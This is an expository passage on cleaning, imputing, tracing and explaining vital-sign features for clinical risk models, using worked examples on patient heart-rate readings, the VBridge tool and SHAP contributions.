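The Zhejiang doctors would be in the same position as the Utrecht reviewer, but with even fewer readings. The Utrecht result comes from one reviewer and concerns blood pressure in adults, so it does not predict how often heart specialists would miss a false heart rate in a child. It is still good evidence that someone with access to the readings can fail to recognise the false ones.

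### Removing artefacts, and removing real events

The simplest remedy is to discard values outside plausible limits. *Identification and Prediction of Clinical Phenotypes in Hospitalized Patients With COVID-19* treats a pulse below 30 or above 250 as missing. Such limits catch absurd entries but not patient B's 135, which is well within them. Studies also set different limits. Li, Freundlich and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging High-Frequency Postoperative ICU Arterial Blood Pressure Data from Electronic Health Records*, removed mean arterial pressures above 150 mmHg, whereas *Intraoperative hypotension and postoperative delirium among older high-risk patients* set the limit at 200. The first study would therefore remove a pressure of 170 as an error, while the second would keep it as a dangerous reading.

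Lower limits can delete real emergencies along with errors. The study of newborns with necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease, removed every zero as "incontrovertible artifact". But a patient in cardiac arrest may also have a heart rate of zero, so the same rule could delete the most important event from the data for a model meant to predict cardiac complications.

Where no preset limits existed, *Predicting Extubation Failure in Intensive Care* (2024) discarded values more than three standard deviations from the mean. This can work when the mean and standard deviation come from a large body of readings, but not within a six-reading window like patient B's, because the artefact inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. B's last reading is 2.2 standard deviations from the mean, the furthest that any one of six readings can be.

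Other rules compare a reading with its neighbours. In minute-by-minute pressures from 1,368 adults after heart surgery, Li's team removed any value that differed by more than 50% from both the minute before and the minute after. They also treated a pressure that did not change for 15 minutes as a fault, which is sensible for a signal that normally varies from minute to minute. The same two rules, applied to patient B's heart rate, would delete the five sound readings, because they are identical, and keep the artefact, because 135 is only 29% above 105.

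A median filter replaces each reading xₙ with yₙ = median{xₙ₋w, …, xₙ, …, xₙ₊w}, the median of that reading and the w readings on each side of it. If w is 1 and B's next reading is 105 again, the filter replaces 135 with 105, but only after that next reading arrives, ten minutes later in this example.

The filter also removes short real events. Suppose a child's pulse, stored every five minutes, is 120, 118, 45, 117 and 121, and the fall to 45 is real. The filter replaces the 45 with 117, which raises the minimum from 45 to 117 and the mean from 104 to about 119. The filtered trace shows no fall. Because the readings are five minutes apart, the episode could have lasted nearly ten minutes.

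Such an episode may have mattered in one of the Zhejiang case studies. Cheng and colleagues describe a doctor who noticed a sudden drop in an infant's pulse at around 2:30 p.m., before the long fall during bypass. The doctor thought the drop marked a rescue and probably explained why lactate had built up in the infant's blood. If a filter had smoothed the trace first, it might have removed the drop.

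The apparent cardiac arrest in the Zhejiang data presents the opposite problem. Cheng's team traced it to a faulty sensor and listed it among several "false positive" patterns that came from misrecorded data. They do not report how they traced it, but Pasma and colleagues describe how anaesthetists handle the same situation. When detached electrodes make the heart appear to have stopped, the anaesthetist checks the arterial pressure and, if that is normal, ignores the alarm. A rule that deletes zeros would remove true arrests as well as false ones. Comparing the pulse with the arterial pressure can distinguish them, so a clinician checking a suspicious pulse needs the pressure from the same minutes. This comparison fails during bypass, because the pump maintains the pressure whether or not the heart is beating.

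More elaborate methods score the signal's quality, for instance by comparing the shape of each pulse wave with earlier ones, or train a model to recognise artefacts. Bergmann, Vakitbilir and colleagues (2025), in *Artifact management methodologies for arterial blood pressure signals*, reviewed 73 papers on such methods and could not name a best one, because the patients, equipment and measures of success differed too much. Some papers report accuracies of 99%. In patients who had had heart surgery, however, the best of three methods found 77% of artefacts, and 36% of the readings it marked were genuine. In one comparison of methods for cuff pressures, the best precision was 9.4%, so over 90% of the readings marked as artefacts were genuine. *Integrating Physiological Data Artifacts Detection With Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports on more than 80 algorithms, most of which had not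 reached clinical practice. Methods that judge the shape of a pulse wave also need the waveform, so they cannot be used on a record with only one number every five minutes.

With error rates like these, flagging a doubtful reading is safer than deleting it, because clinicians can overrule a wrong flag but not a deletion they don't know about. The software can mark the reading and compute the feature with and without it. For patient B, this gives trends of 25.7 and zero, so the clinician can see that the whole trend depends on one questionable value. For patient A, removing any single reading leaves the trend at 24. Flagging takes more work, because the designer has to show the flag on the screen and the clinician has to decide what to do about it.

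### Values that nobody measured

Deleting readings leaves gaps, and most algorithms need a number in every column. Developers therefore impute, or fill the gaps with estimates. In the review by Dong and colleagues, 93 of 190 surgical studies imputed missing values. About half of these used a simple substitute, such as the mean or median of the other patients.

Karim's team replaced missing values with the median. Summaries of systolic pressure were missing for 5,629 of the 51,598 patients (10.9%), so the model received a typical patient's pressure for each of them. Few people spend a day in intensive care without a blood pressure measurement. More likely, the hospital had stored some pressures under codes that the researchers did not extract. If so, a nurse could have seen a dangerously low pressure on the monitor while the model used a normal one. Another 1,452 patients had a mean pressure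 but no standard deviation, presumably because the researchers found only one reading for each.

Many teams carry the last value forward until a new one arrives. If patient A's monitor had stopped recording after the third reading, this method would produce 100, 104, 108, 108, 108 and 108. The trend would fall from 24 to 8.9, so a patient who was steadily getting worse would appear to be levelling off. Drawing a straight line across the gap avoids this when a later reading exists, but it hides any change in between.

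Li's team used a more careful method. After cleaning, 30.7% of the minutes in their patients' first 24 hours had no pressure reading. The team filled these gaps in 50 different ways, using each patient's other data, to see how much the results depended on the guesses. They then tested the method on 300 patients with nearly complete records by deleting readings and filling them in again. Most estimates were close, except for time spent in the lowest range, below 55 mmHg. In the test that deleted four hours of readings, patients had spent 0.7% of that time in this range, but the filled-in values gave 2.3%. The difference is only 1.6 percentage points, but it more than triples the estimated time at the pressures that worry clinicians most.

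The test was also easier than real life because the researchers deleted readings at random. They acknowledge that real gaps have causes. Staff remove the arterial line early when a patient is doing well, whereas sicker patients are more likely to have a line fail or to leave the unit for scans.

To check a prediction, a clinician most needs to be able to tell imputed values from measurements. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) gave its model an extra input, set to 0 or 1, to show whether a value was imputed. The same marker would be just as useful to the clinician.

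### When the frequency of measurement predicts the outcome

Gaps in the readings have causes, so they can help predict what happens to a patient. In *'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015) examined 16,795 sets of observations from 200 patients after surgery. Of the incomplete sets, 15.1% contained a value that should have led to an alert, compared with 7.6% of the complete ones.

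Models can learn from whether and how often something was measured. In the neural network built by Shickel and colleagues, frequent oxygen saturation measurements were associated with a lower risk of every complication. Having a body mass index on file from the past year was associated with a higher risk, and was among the four most important features for eight of the nine complications, although the value of the index hardly mattered. A recorded index may be a sign of earlier contact with the hospital, and so of earlier illness.

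A pattern like this depends on local habits, so it may not hold in another hospital. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested this by predicting death in hospital among adults who had spent 48 hours in intensive care. Pike trained models on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC and tested them on 21,682 later patients from the same hospital, then on 43,878 patients from 204 other American hospitals in the eICU database.

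Pike compared three sets of inputs. The first was mainly the latest values. The second added summaries of how the values had changed, such as trends and variability, and the third added when and how often staff had taken measurements. The results below are AUROCs, which give the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

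| Inputs | Same hospital, later patients | 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus summaries of change | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus measurement patterns | 0.876 | 0.818 |

The summaries of change improved prediction both in the original hospital and elsewhere. Measurement patterns helped a little in the original hospital but gave no clear benefit elsewhere. They made the predictions slightly worse when Pike counted every hospital equally, regardless of size.

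Measurement patterns can still help a model outside the place where it learned them. When Pike trained the models on eICU, which covers many hospitals, the patterns improved predictions both in eICU hospitals left out of the training and in Boston. They still did when Pike cut the training group to 7,762 patients, so the variety of hospitals may matter more than the number of patients, although the two databases also differ in other ways.

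The models that used measurement patterns were also more fragile. Pike removed the last 12 hours of readings and compared the result with removing the same number at random. The loss in accuracy was more than four times as large for the models with measurement patterns as for those with summaries of change alone. When Pike kept only a quarter of the readings in another test, the advantage of measurement patterns within eICU became a disadvantage. Retraining on similarly sparse records restored the advantage, but the retrained models then did worse on complete records. Although these were simulations on adults, a hospital that changes its charting system or the frequency of its nursing rounds would be wise to retest such a model.

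Features of this kind are hard for a clinician to check because the readings can be real and correctly summarised while part of the risk score reflects how often staff took them. A nurse who is concerned and starts measuring every ten minutes could change the score without any change in the child. Clinicians should therefore be able to inspect the number of readings, clearly labelled as a measure of staff activity.

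### Summaries or whole traces

Shickel's comparison could not show whether a model predicts better from the whole trace than from summaries, because the algorithm differed as well as the input. A study from the same university helps to separate the two effects. In *Added Value of Intraoperative Data for Predicting Postoperative Complications*, Datta, Loftus and colleagues (2019) used the same 52,529 operations and also tested on 11,969 of them. They reduced the traces to summaries such as the minimum, maximum, mean and variability, and fed these to a random forest, an algorithm that combines many decision trees. The table gives the AUROCs of the models that used data from before and during surgery.

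| Outcome | Logistic regression on summaries | Random forest on summaries | Neural network on traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 48 hours in the ICU | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| More than 48 hours on a ventilator | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Neurological complications | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Death in hospital | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

With a more flexible algorithm, the summaries predicted three of the four outcomes about as well as the traces or better, so most of the network's lead over logistic regression on those three probably came from the algorithm. The comparison was not controlled, however. For example, the two teams recorded somewhat different rates of complications in the same patients, so they can't have defined complications identically. The network predicted the length of the ICU stay better than both summary models did, and the traces may have contained useful information about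 it that the summaries had lost.

Artefacts can also affect whole-trace models. *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series* (2019) describes a model that reads uncleaned ICU records. It sorts each measurement into ranges, and impossible pH values end up in ranges of their own. The paper suggests that different kinds of outlier may be associated with slightly different outcomes. If so, a model can gain accuracy from a recording error, perhaps because certain errors occur more often with very sick patients. A doctor could not check a prediction based on such an error by examining the patient.

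Summaries have a large advantage for checking because a clinician or a colleague can recompute them. If patient B's trend looks odd, they can work it out again from six readings and find that it depends entirely on the last. A network that reads traces spares the clinician from learning what "trend" means, but gives them no defined quantity to check. An explanation method may highlight the minutes that influenced the output, but the clinician has to guess whether the network responded to the level, the rise or the noise. Cheng and colleagues warn that their own tool would be less effective with features that a network has learned for itself, because the connection between those features and the records can become very complex.

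On current evidence, a hospital that wants checkable predictions has little reason to give up summaries for accuracy. It should first try a better algorithm on the summaries it has, then train that algorithm on richer ones, such as trends calculated both with and without flagged readings. If a model that uses the whole trace still predicts the complication much better, the hospital must decide whether the added accuracy justifies using predictions its doctors can't recompute.

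## Keeping the path from each summary back to its readings

A clinician can recompute patient B's trend only if the software can show the six readings behind it and the formula used to calculate it. Software can easily lose both once it has built a table with one row per patient, because the model uses only that table.

### Properties that matter for checking

Zytek and colleagues listed properties that users may need a model's features to have. Five of these matter for checking a prediction, and the table applies their definitions to intensive care.

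| Property | Definition | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Uses words or codes the user knows | "Mean heart rate" | "x12" |
| Understandable | Refers to something in the real world that the user can reason about | Age | The logarithm of creatinine |
| Meaningful | The user has reason to think it is related to the outcome | Time on bypass | Whether the hospital has a body mass index on file |
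| Trackable | Software can link it accurately to the raw data it came from | A mean heart rate that opens its trace | A "stability score" with no record of its inputs |
| Simulatable | Trackable, and the user knows enough to recompute it | "Slope of the line fitted to all heart rates during surgery, in beats per minute per hour" | "Heart rate over time" |

Every simulatable feature is trackable, but a feature can be easy to read and still fail to meet the other criteria. In the child-abuse screening project, one feature recorded that both parents' dates of birth were missing. The screeners understood this feature, but the model associated it with lower risk, "which I can't imagine is protective", one screener said.

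To check whether the readings are real, a clinician needs the feature to be trackable. To check whether the feature means what they think it means, they need it to be understandable and, if it is calculated, simulatable. Meaningful features make it easier to judge whether the prediction fits the patient, though that judgement also requires knowledge from outside the model.

Researchers often call features "interpretable" without saying which of these properties they mean. Zytek's team searched 19 leading conferences and journals for papers since 2015 that mentioned both machine learning and interpretable features, or a close equivalent. Only 30 of the 106 papers they found defined the phrase, even briefly. Seven of those 30 counted a feature as interpretable if people had chosen or designed it, or would have chosen something similar. The trend of systolic pressure meets that standard, although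 the Zhejiang doctors could not interpret it. Forty-nine papers claimed to produce interpretable features, but only 18 of those gave a concrete definition, and only one paper in the review measured interpretability by testing users. The search would have missed papers that discuss the same problem in other words, so the counts are better evidence of how people use the phrase than of the field as a whole.

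### Trackable but not simulatable

Suppose a screen shows a feature called "heart rate over time" for patients A and B, with a link that opens their readings. The link makes the feature trackable, but the name could describe at least three different formulas.

| Possible meaning | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the fitted line (beats per minute per hour) | 24 | 25.7 |
| Last reading minus the mean | 10 | 25 |
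| Last reading minus the first | 20 | 30 |

The two patients have almost the same slope, but if the feature is the last reading minus the mean, B's value is two and a half times A's. A doctor who has all the readings but not the formula can't recompute the value, so the feature is not simulatable.

The word "slope" doesn't tell a doctor what unit the number is in. Featuretools, a software library for generating features, has a function called Trend, which it defines as the slope of the linear trend of a list of values over their times. The definition gives no unit, but the library's worked example has an answer of −0.053, which is correct if the unit is change per minute. In that unit, patient A's trend is 0.4, and a doctor who expected beats per minute per hour would think the heart rate was almost steady. Before printing a unit beside a trend, a developer should check it by running the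 function on readings with a known slope.

Zytek and colleagues argue that features for the Zhejiang doctors had to be simulatable. The doctors knew nothing about machine learning and were used to making decisions with full access to the patient's data, especially vital-sign traces. Zytek and colleagues say designers can meet this need by connecting features to the data and marking imputed values. By their own definitions, however, those steps only make a feature trackable, because a doctor also needs the formula to simulate it.

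The argument also rests on what doctors are used to, and the team did not test whether simulatable features helped doctors catch errors. A better reason to want these features is that doctors can anticipate how a false reading would affect them. For example, a doctor who knows that the trend is a fitted slope can work out that an odd reading at the end of the window matters more than one in the middle, and will look there first. With about 413 vital-sign data points per child in the Zhejiang data, software should do the recomputing, but the doctor needs to know the formula well enough to make this kind of judgement.

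### How Deep Feature Synthesis builds a feature

The code that Cheng and colleagues released for VBridge generates features by a method called Deep Feature Synthesis, which follows the links between the tables of a database. Kanter and Veeramachaneni (2015), in *Deep Feature Synthesis*, introduced the method. "Deep" here means that calculations stack on top of one another, and has nothing to do with neural networks. For a hospital's data, the steps are roughly these:

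1. The developer loads the records as separate tables, such as patients, operations and readings, and specifies how they link. Each reading carries the number of an operation, and each operation carries the number of a patient.
2. The developer chooses the table the predictions are about. If this is the table of operations, each operation will become one row of features.
3. The software follows the link from an operation to its readings, gathers all those with the same operation number, and applies functions such as the mean, standard deviation, trend and count. Each result becomes a new column. A condition can limit the calculation to one vital sign.
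4. The software also follows links in the other direction, for example to copy a patient's sex into the row for the operation.
5. It then repeats the process with the new columns as its material, up to a depth the developer sets.

When a summary combines several calculations, their order can change the result. Suppose a child has had two operations, with 60 heart rate readings averaging 118 in the first and 20 averaging 126 in the second. If the software averages the readings from each operation and then averages the two results, it gets 122. A doctor who averages all 80 readings gets 120, and may conclude that the software has made a mistake. To recompute the feature, the doctor needs to know the order of the steps as well as the readings.

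### Recovering one patient's readings

The example that comes with the VBridge code predicts whether patients in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database, will die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours of their admission. One of its features is called MEAN(CHARTEVENTS.VALUENUM WHERE ITEMID = 220181). This is the average of the values in the chart events table that have item code 220181, MIMIC's code for the mean pressure from a blood pressure cuff. A programmer can use the name to trace the feature back to its readings, but a nurse would need a translation.

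For admission 172454, the feature's value is 73.046512. To show a clinician where the number came from, software can retrace the path:

1. Find every chart event with that admission number.
2. Keep those with the code for mean cuff pressure.
3. Discard any from after the first 48 hours.
4. List the remaining values with their times.
5. Average them again and compare the result with the stored feature.

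If the pressures are whole numbers, the list must contain at least 43 of them, because no smaller set can average 73.046512. Two of the five admissions in the example have no value for this feature, so their paths lead to an empty list, and the screen should show that plainly.

The software uses the comparison in the fifth step to check whether the path from the summary to its readings still works. If a nurse has corrected a chart entry since the model ran, the new average will differ from the one the model received. Doctors need the stored average to understand the prediction, but the new one may be a reason to run the model again. To show both, the hospital has to keep a copy of the readings as they stood at the time of the prediction.

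Data cleaning can prevent doctors from tracing a summary back to the original readings. If a filter replaces a child's real pulse of 45 with 117 before the readings enter the table, a doctor who follows the link will find only 117. Storing the original and cleaned values side by side, and linking to both, solves this.

Developers can also use Featuretools to draw a feature's lineage graph, a diagram of the steps from the original columns to the finished feature. Alteryx, the company behind the library, recommends using these graphs to check that a feature doesn't rely on data it shouldn't use. For example, a developer might discover that a feature meant to predict an infection draws on a table of antibiotics given to treat one. But the graph is the same for every patient. It can show that a feature is the mean of the heart rate column, but someone checking one child's prediction still needs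 that child's readings.

### Finding the readings that influenced a feature

Opening several hundred readings does not tell a busy doctor where to look. Cheng and colleagues list "influential records" as one of the three kinds of explanation that VBridge offers, alongside contributions and a tool for changing values. For a vital sign, the published method looks for the periods that most affected a feature:

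1. Take a short stretch of readings and replace it with substitute values.
2. Recompute the feature from the altered trace.
3. Record the relative change, which is the difference between the new and old values divided by the old one.
4. Slide along the trace and do the same for the next stretch.
5. Choose a threshold, and treat the stretches whose change exceeds it as influential.

The simplest version replaces one reading at a time with the reading before it. This changes the trends of patients A and B as follows.

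| Reading that the software replaces | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | +9% | +3% | −3% | −9% | −14% |
| Patient B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100% |

With a threshold of 50%, the software would highlight B's artefact and nothing in A. At 10%, it would highlight each patient's last reading, although nothing is wrong with A's. An influential reading is one the feature depends on, and the clinician still has to check whether it is real.

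The length of the stretch matters as much as the threshold. Suppose B's sensor had failed for the last three readings, giving 105, 105, 105, 135, 135 and 135. Replacing one reading at a time with the reading before it changes the trend by 11% for the fourth reading and not at all for the fifth and sixth, because each of those follows another false 135. Replacing all three with 105 removes the whole trend. Software that tries only one length will miss faults that last longer, so it should try several.

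Relative change also works badly when the feature is close to zero. A pulse that falls during bypass and recovers might read 120, 80, 60, 60, 80 and 122, with a trend of only 1.7 beats per minute per hour. Replacing the second reading with the first moves the trend to −18.9, a change of 1,200%. Four of the five possible replacements change the trend by 200% or more, so almost any threshold would highlight most of the operation. When the trend is exactly zero, the calculation would divide by zero. Dividing the change by the feature's usual spread among comparable patients would avoid both problems.

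### Why a fitted line finds nothing

The published version of the method replaces each stretch of readings with a fitted line instead of carrying the previous reading forward. If that line is the ordinary least-squares line through the same readings, the method can't work for the mean or the trend.

Let S be the stretch, and let x̂ᵢ be the height of the fitted line at time tᵢ. Least squares chooses the line that makes Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² over S as small as possible. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to the line's height and its slope are both zero, which gives two conditions:

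Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ) = 0 and Σtᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ) = 0, adding over S.

Replacing the readings in S with the line therefore leaves Σxᵢ and Σtᵢxᵢ unchanged in the stretch, and so in the whole window. The mean is Σxᵢ / n, and the trend, multiplied out, is (Σtᵢxᵢ − t̄Σxᵢ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². The times and the number of readings also stay the same, so neither the mean nor the trend changes, whichever stretch the software picks.

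Patient B's last three readings, 105, 105 and 135, show this. The least-squares line through them gives 100, 115 and 130. Replacing the readings with these values leaves B's mean at 110 and the trend at 25.7, so the artefact that produced the entire trend gets a score of zero. The standard deviation falls from 11.2 to 10, and the maximum from 135 to 130. If a stretch has only one or two readings, the line passes through them exactly and no feature changes.

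The choice of substitute decides what the method can find.

| What the software does | Change in A's trend | Change in B's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the last reading with the one before | −14% | −100% |
| Replaces the last three readings with their own fitted line | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes the last reading | 0 | −100% |

Deletion gives the clearest result for these two patients, because it leaves A's trend unchanged and removes B's. The result is less clear elsewhere in the trace. Deleting B's first reading, which is sound, raises the trend by 40%, because the remaining line covers less time and the artefact affects it more. Another option is to draw a straight line between the readings on either side of the stretch, ignoring those inside it. This avoids the algebraic problem, but it needs a reading on both sides, so it doesn't work at the ends of a window, where errors affect the trend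 most.

The guide to the released VBridge code does not explain how the program chooses the values that replace a stretch of readings. If the program highlights periods for a mean or a trend, it cannot be fitting an ordinary least-squares line to the readings it replaces. Anyone who plans to use it can check this in a few minutes by entering patient B's six readings and seeing whether the program highlights the last one.

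### Undoing transforms

Developers often process features further before the model uses them. They rescale numbers, turn categories into columns and fill gaps, because many algorithms need the data in that form. Zytek and colleagues call these steps model-ready transforms and argue that software should reverse them before showing anything to a decision-maker. Some are easy to reverse with arithmetic, but others destroy information, so the software can undo them only if it has kept the original values.

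Scaling is easy to reverse. Developers often standardise a feature by subtracting its mean μ across the training patients and dividing by its standard deviation σ, so z = (x − μ) / σ. If the training patients' mean heart rates averaged 120 with a standard deviation of 15, a child's mean of 90 enters the model as −2. Software can recover the original with x = μ + σz if it uses the training values of μ and σ. If it used figures from this month's patients instead, say 130 and 15, it would convert −2 to 100, and nothing on the screen would indicate the error. Storing 90 alongside −2 is safest because it avoids the calculation.

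Zytek's team makes an exception when the relative position is itself informative. That may apply to unfamiliar features such as the standard deviation of the pulse, for which all six Zhejiang doctors wanted a reference range. But μ and σ describe everyone in the training data, whereas a newborn's doctor needs a comparison with other newborns.

Categories are nearly as easy to reverse. Many models can't take words as input, so developers turn "type of surgery" into a set of true-or-false columns, one for each type (one-hot encoding). The software then finds the column marked true and prints its name. The child welfare screeners found "gender is male: TRUE" confusing, and the team showed them "gender: MALE" instead. If every column is false, the software needs a rule for what to print, because the patient may have had a type of surgery that wasn't in the training data.

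No formula can recover the original numbers once they have been sorted into bins. In the paper's example from a forest dataset, elevations of 3,179 and 3,123 metres both become "Medium". Similarly, a heart rate bin of 100 to 140 would hold both a child at 101 and a child at 139, and a doctor could tell them apart only by checking the stored readings.

No formula can reverse imputation either, so the software has to mark each estimate when it fills the gap. The same research group learned that users want such marks when satellite engineers were confused by a tool whose display did not distinguish real data from imputed data. An aggregate feature needs a more detailed mark than yes or no. If patient A's monitor had stopped after three readings and the software had carried the last one forward, "3 of 6 readings measured" would be a far better warning than a general note that the trend contains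 imputed data.

Reversing transforms carries a risk because the screen then shows something other than what the model received. Zytek and colleagues warn that a developer could hide a feature inside a broad concept. In their example, a model that predicts reoffending uses race, but the explanation includes it under "socioeconomic factors". In an ICU, a group called "circulatory stability" could combine blood pressures with the number of times staff measured them, and a doctor would not know that nursing activity had affected the score. Where software can run a transform in both directions, developers can put the displayed values through the original processing again and confirm that the model gives the same prediction. For broad concepts, the clinician should be able to open the group and see every feature in it.

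### Features with no simple path back

Some features can be traced back to their readings, but there are too many readings for a doctor to check easily. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, replaces a set of columns with weighted sums of all of them. Software could trace each sum back to its inputs, but it would then show the doctor most of the patient's record. Features that a neural network learns can have the same problem, and no short formula describes them.

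Software for these models can still point to records. Kumo's *Prediction explainability*, the documentation for a commercial system that makes predictions from linked tables, describes a view that shows the records around the subject of a prediction, such as a patient or customer, and picks out the most influential ones. To a doctor, this might look much like the list of readings behind a mean. But that list contains exactly the readings used in the calculation, whereas a record's influence on a learned model is an estimate, so a record missing from Kumo's view may still have affected the output.

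A developer can at least test such a list by removing the highest-ranked records and running the model again. The developer then compares the resulting change in the prediction with the change from removing the same number of other records at random. If the two changes are about the same size, the list does not help a doctor choose which records to check.

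## Explaining which summaries drove the prediction

A child in the Zhejiang data can have hundreds of features, and no doctor has time to trace every one back to its readings. Doctors can use each feature's contribution to the prediction to decide which to look at first. VBridge computes these contributions with SHAP, as the pilot did, but SHAP can give a misleading ranking when several features summarise the same trace.

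### How SHAP divides a prediction

In game theory, the Shapley value is a way of sharing a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. SHAP treats the features as the players, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's prediction and the model's average prediction. If there are n features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

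The sum covers every set S of the other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the average prediction when the model has this patient's values only for the features in S, so v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in that average when the patient's value for feature i is added. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

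Suppose a model uses only the mean and trend of patient A's heart rate, and gives these invented results.

| Values the model has for patient A | Average estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Mean only | 0.26 |
| Trend only | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.40 |

Two features can be added to the estimate in two orders. Adding the mean first raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.26, a gain of 0.06. Adding it after the trend raises the estimate from 0.24 to 0.40, a gain of 0.16. The mean's contribution is the average of these gains, 0.11. The same calculation for the trend gives (0.04 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.09. The two contributions sum to 0.20, the full difference between the average prediction and patient A's.

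On its own, the mean adds only 0.06 and the trend only 0.04, which together make up half of the increase. The other half appears only when the model has both, and SHAP splits it equally between them. A doctor who took "+0.11" to be the effect of the mean alone would overestimate that effect.

The number of sets of features doubles with each extra feature and passes a million at 20, so software usually estimates the contributions or uses a shortcut designed for one type of model. Many tools work in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a probability p, and convert only the total into a probability. On that scale, a contribution of +0.5 raises one patient's predicted risk from 10% to about 15% and another's from 50% to about 62%. A screen that shows contributions should therefore state their unit.

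### Several summaries of one trace

The mean, median, minimum and maximum of a heart rate tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a fast heart rate adds 0.12 to a child's estimated risk, and these four summaries carry the same information. If SHAP divides the credit evenly, each gets 0.03. If the child's age contributes 0.05, age ranks first, although heart rate contributes more than twice as much in total. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) points out that the features in a large correlated set may all rank outside the top ten for this reason.

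How SHAP divides the credit depends on how the software fills in the features outside S when it calculates v(S). Kernel SHAP, a widely used version, takes values from other patients, whether or not they fit the values already fixed. Other versions use only values that fit. If a model uses the mean and ignores the minimum, and the two always move in step, Kernel SHAP gives the minimum no credit, while the other versions split the credit equally between them.

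| How the software supplies absent values | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| From any patient | 0.12 | 0 |
| Only values that fit the known ones | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Borrowing values from any patient correctly shows that the model ignores the minimum, but it also tests the model on impossible combinations, such as a mean below the minimum, where a more complicated model might behave strangely. Supplying only values that fit the patient's other summaries avoids this problem but gives half the credit to the minimum, which the model never uses. The 2019 paper compared Kernel SHAP with a method that accounts for correlation on two example predictions, and the contributions differed greatly for most groups of features. A doctor who wants to know what went into the model needs a different calculation from one who wants to know which information mattered, so developers should record which version their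 software uses.

### Adding summaries into groups

Grouping related features reduces the ranking problem, because the software adds the contributions of the four heart rate summaries back up to 0.12. In VBridge, Cheng and colleagues grouped the summaries by vital sign, then put those groups inside larger ones for the periods before and during surgery. When the doctor P5 examined the prediction for the two-month-old described earlier, the total for the surgical period was much larger than the total for the period before. P5 opened the surgical group and worked down to the individual features.

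But a total can hide contributions with opposite signs. Suppose a child's mean pulse contributes +0.10 and its trend −0.09, perhaps because the pulse was fast but slowing, so the group's total is +0.01. P5 had set the list to show only the five highest contributions, and this group would probably not be among them. The doctor would then never open a trace in which one false reading could change the prediction considerably. To avoid this, the software can show the increases and decreases separately and rank the group by their combined size, 0.19.

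Cheng's team describes a group's total as an approximation of what would happen if the model lost the whole group, but the approximation can be poor. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.12 only when the model has the mean pulse, the pulse trend and the lactate level all at once. Each feature gets 0.04, so the two pulse features total 0.08, but removing both would lower the estimate by 0.12. *groupShapley* (2021) instead treats the whole group as one player, which would give the pulse group and lactate 0.06 each. The three figures for the pulse group (0.08, 0.12 and 0.06) are all correct but measure different things, so the label on the screen has to make clear which one the doctor is looking at.

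### Reference ranges from comparable patients

A feature's contribution doesn't show a doctor whether its value is unusual. P5 found an explanation citing a mean pulse's high contribution easier to accept if it also described the pulse as below the reference range. Heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP's bar charts, but some wanted normal ranges added.

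In VBridge, the doctor chooses a comparison group, such as patients of a similar age. The software then calculates the 95% confidence interval of the mean for those in the group who had no complications. P5's group contained 869 infants, of whom 550 had no complications.

This interval is the wrong one for judging an individual child, because it shows how precisely the software has estimated the group's average. If values follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, about 95% of patients fall within μ ± 1.96σ. The confidence interval for the mean is μ ± 1.96σ/√n, where n is the number of patients. With 550 patients, the confidence interval is about 23 times narrower than the range that covers 95% of patients.

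Suppose the mean pulse during surgery averages 130 in infants without complications, with a standard deviation of 15. About 95% of these infants have a mean pulse between 101 and 159. But most of them fall outside the confidence interval for the average, so they would be labelled abnormal if that interval were used as the normal range.

| Infants without complications | 95% confidence interval of their mean | Share of these infants outside it |
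|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125.8 to 134.2 | 78% |
| 550 | 128.7 to 131.3 | 93% |
| 5,000 | 129.6 to 130.4 | 98% |

The software flags more ordinary infants as the hospital collects more data. Using the range that contains the middle 95% of the comparison group's values fixes this. It also works for features that don't follow a bell curve.

VBridge may not always work as its designers describe. In another case study, the doctor P1 looked at an 11-month-old's pulse, oxygen saturation and lactate during surgery and saw no stretches outside the reference range. A pulse could hardly stay within a band of two or three beats for a whole operation, so the range drawn on the traces was probably wider than the published definition implies. A hospital can test its own software by measuring the share of its patients without complications that each range flags, which should be about 5%.

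Even with a correct range, a child with 100 features and nothing wrong would have about five of them flagged. A doctor can make the comparison group more similar to the child, but that makes it smaller, and with 40 patients the lower limit depends almost entirely on the one or two lowest values. A single range for the whole operation also doesn't account for its stages, so it would mark a low pulse on bypass as abnormal. Cheng's team planned to add ranges that change during the operation.

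### Changing a value to see what happens

VBridge also has a what-if function for abnormal values. It moves one feature just far enough to enter the reference range, then recalculates the prediction and that feature's contribution. P5 tried this with the two-month-old's surgery time and bypass time, both unusually long. Neither adjustment noticeably changed the prediction, and P5 concluded that other factors were still important.

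Another possible explanation is that a long bypass lengthens the operation, so when the software shortened only one of the two times, the other was still a sign of a long operation. Shortening both might have lowered the predicted risk.

Changing one aggregate feature can also produce a patient who could not exist. If a doctor lowers patient A's mean from 110 to 95 and the software leaves the other features unchanged, the mean will be below the minimum, which is impossible for any set of readings. The model will still produce a risk.

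| | Mean | Minimum | Maximum | Trend | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
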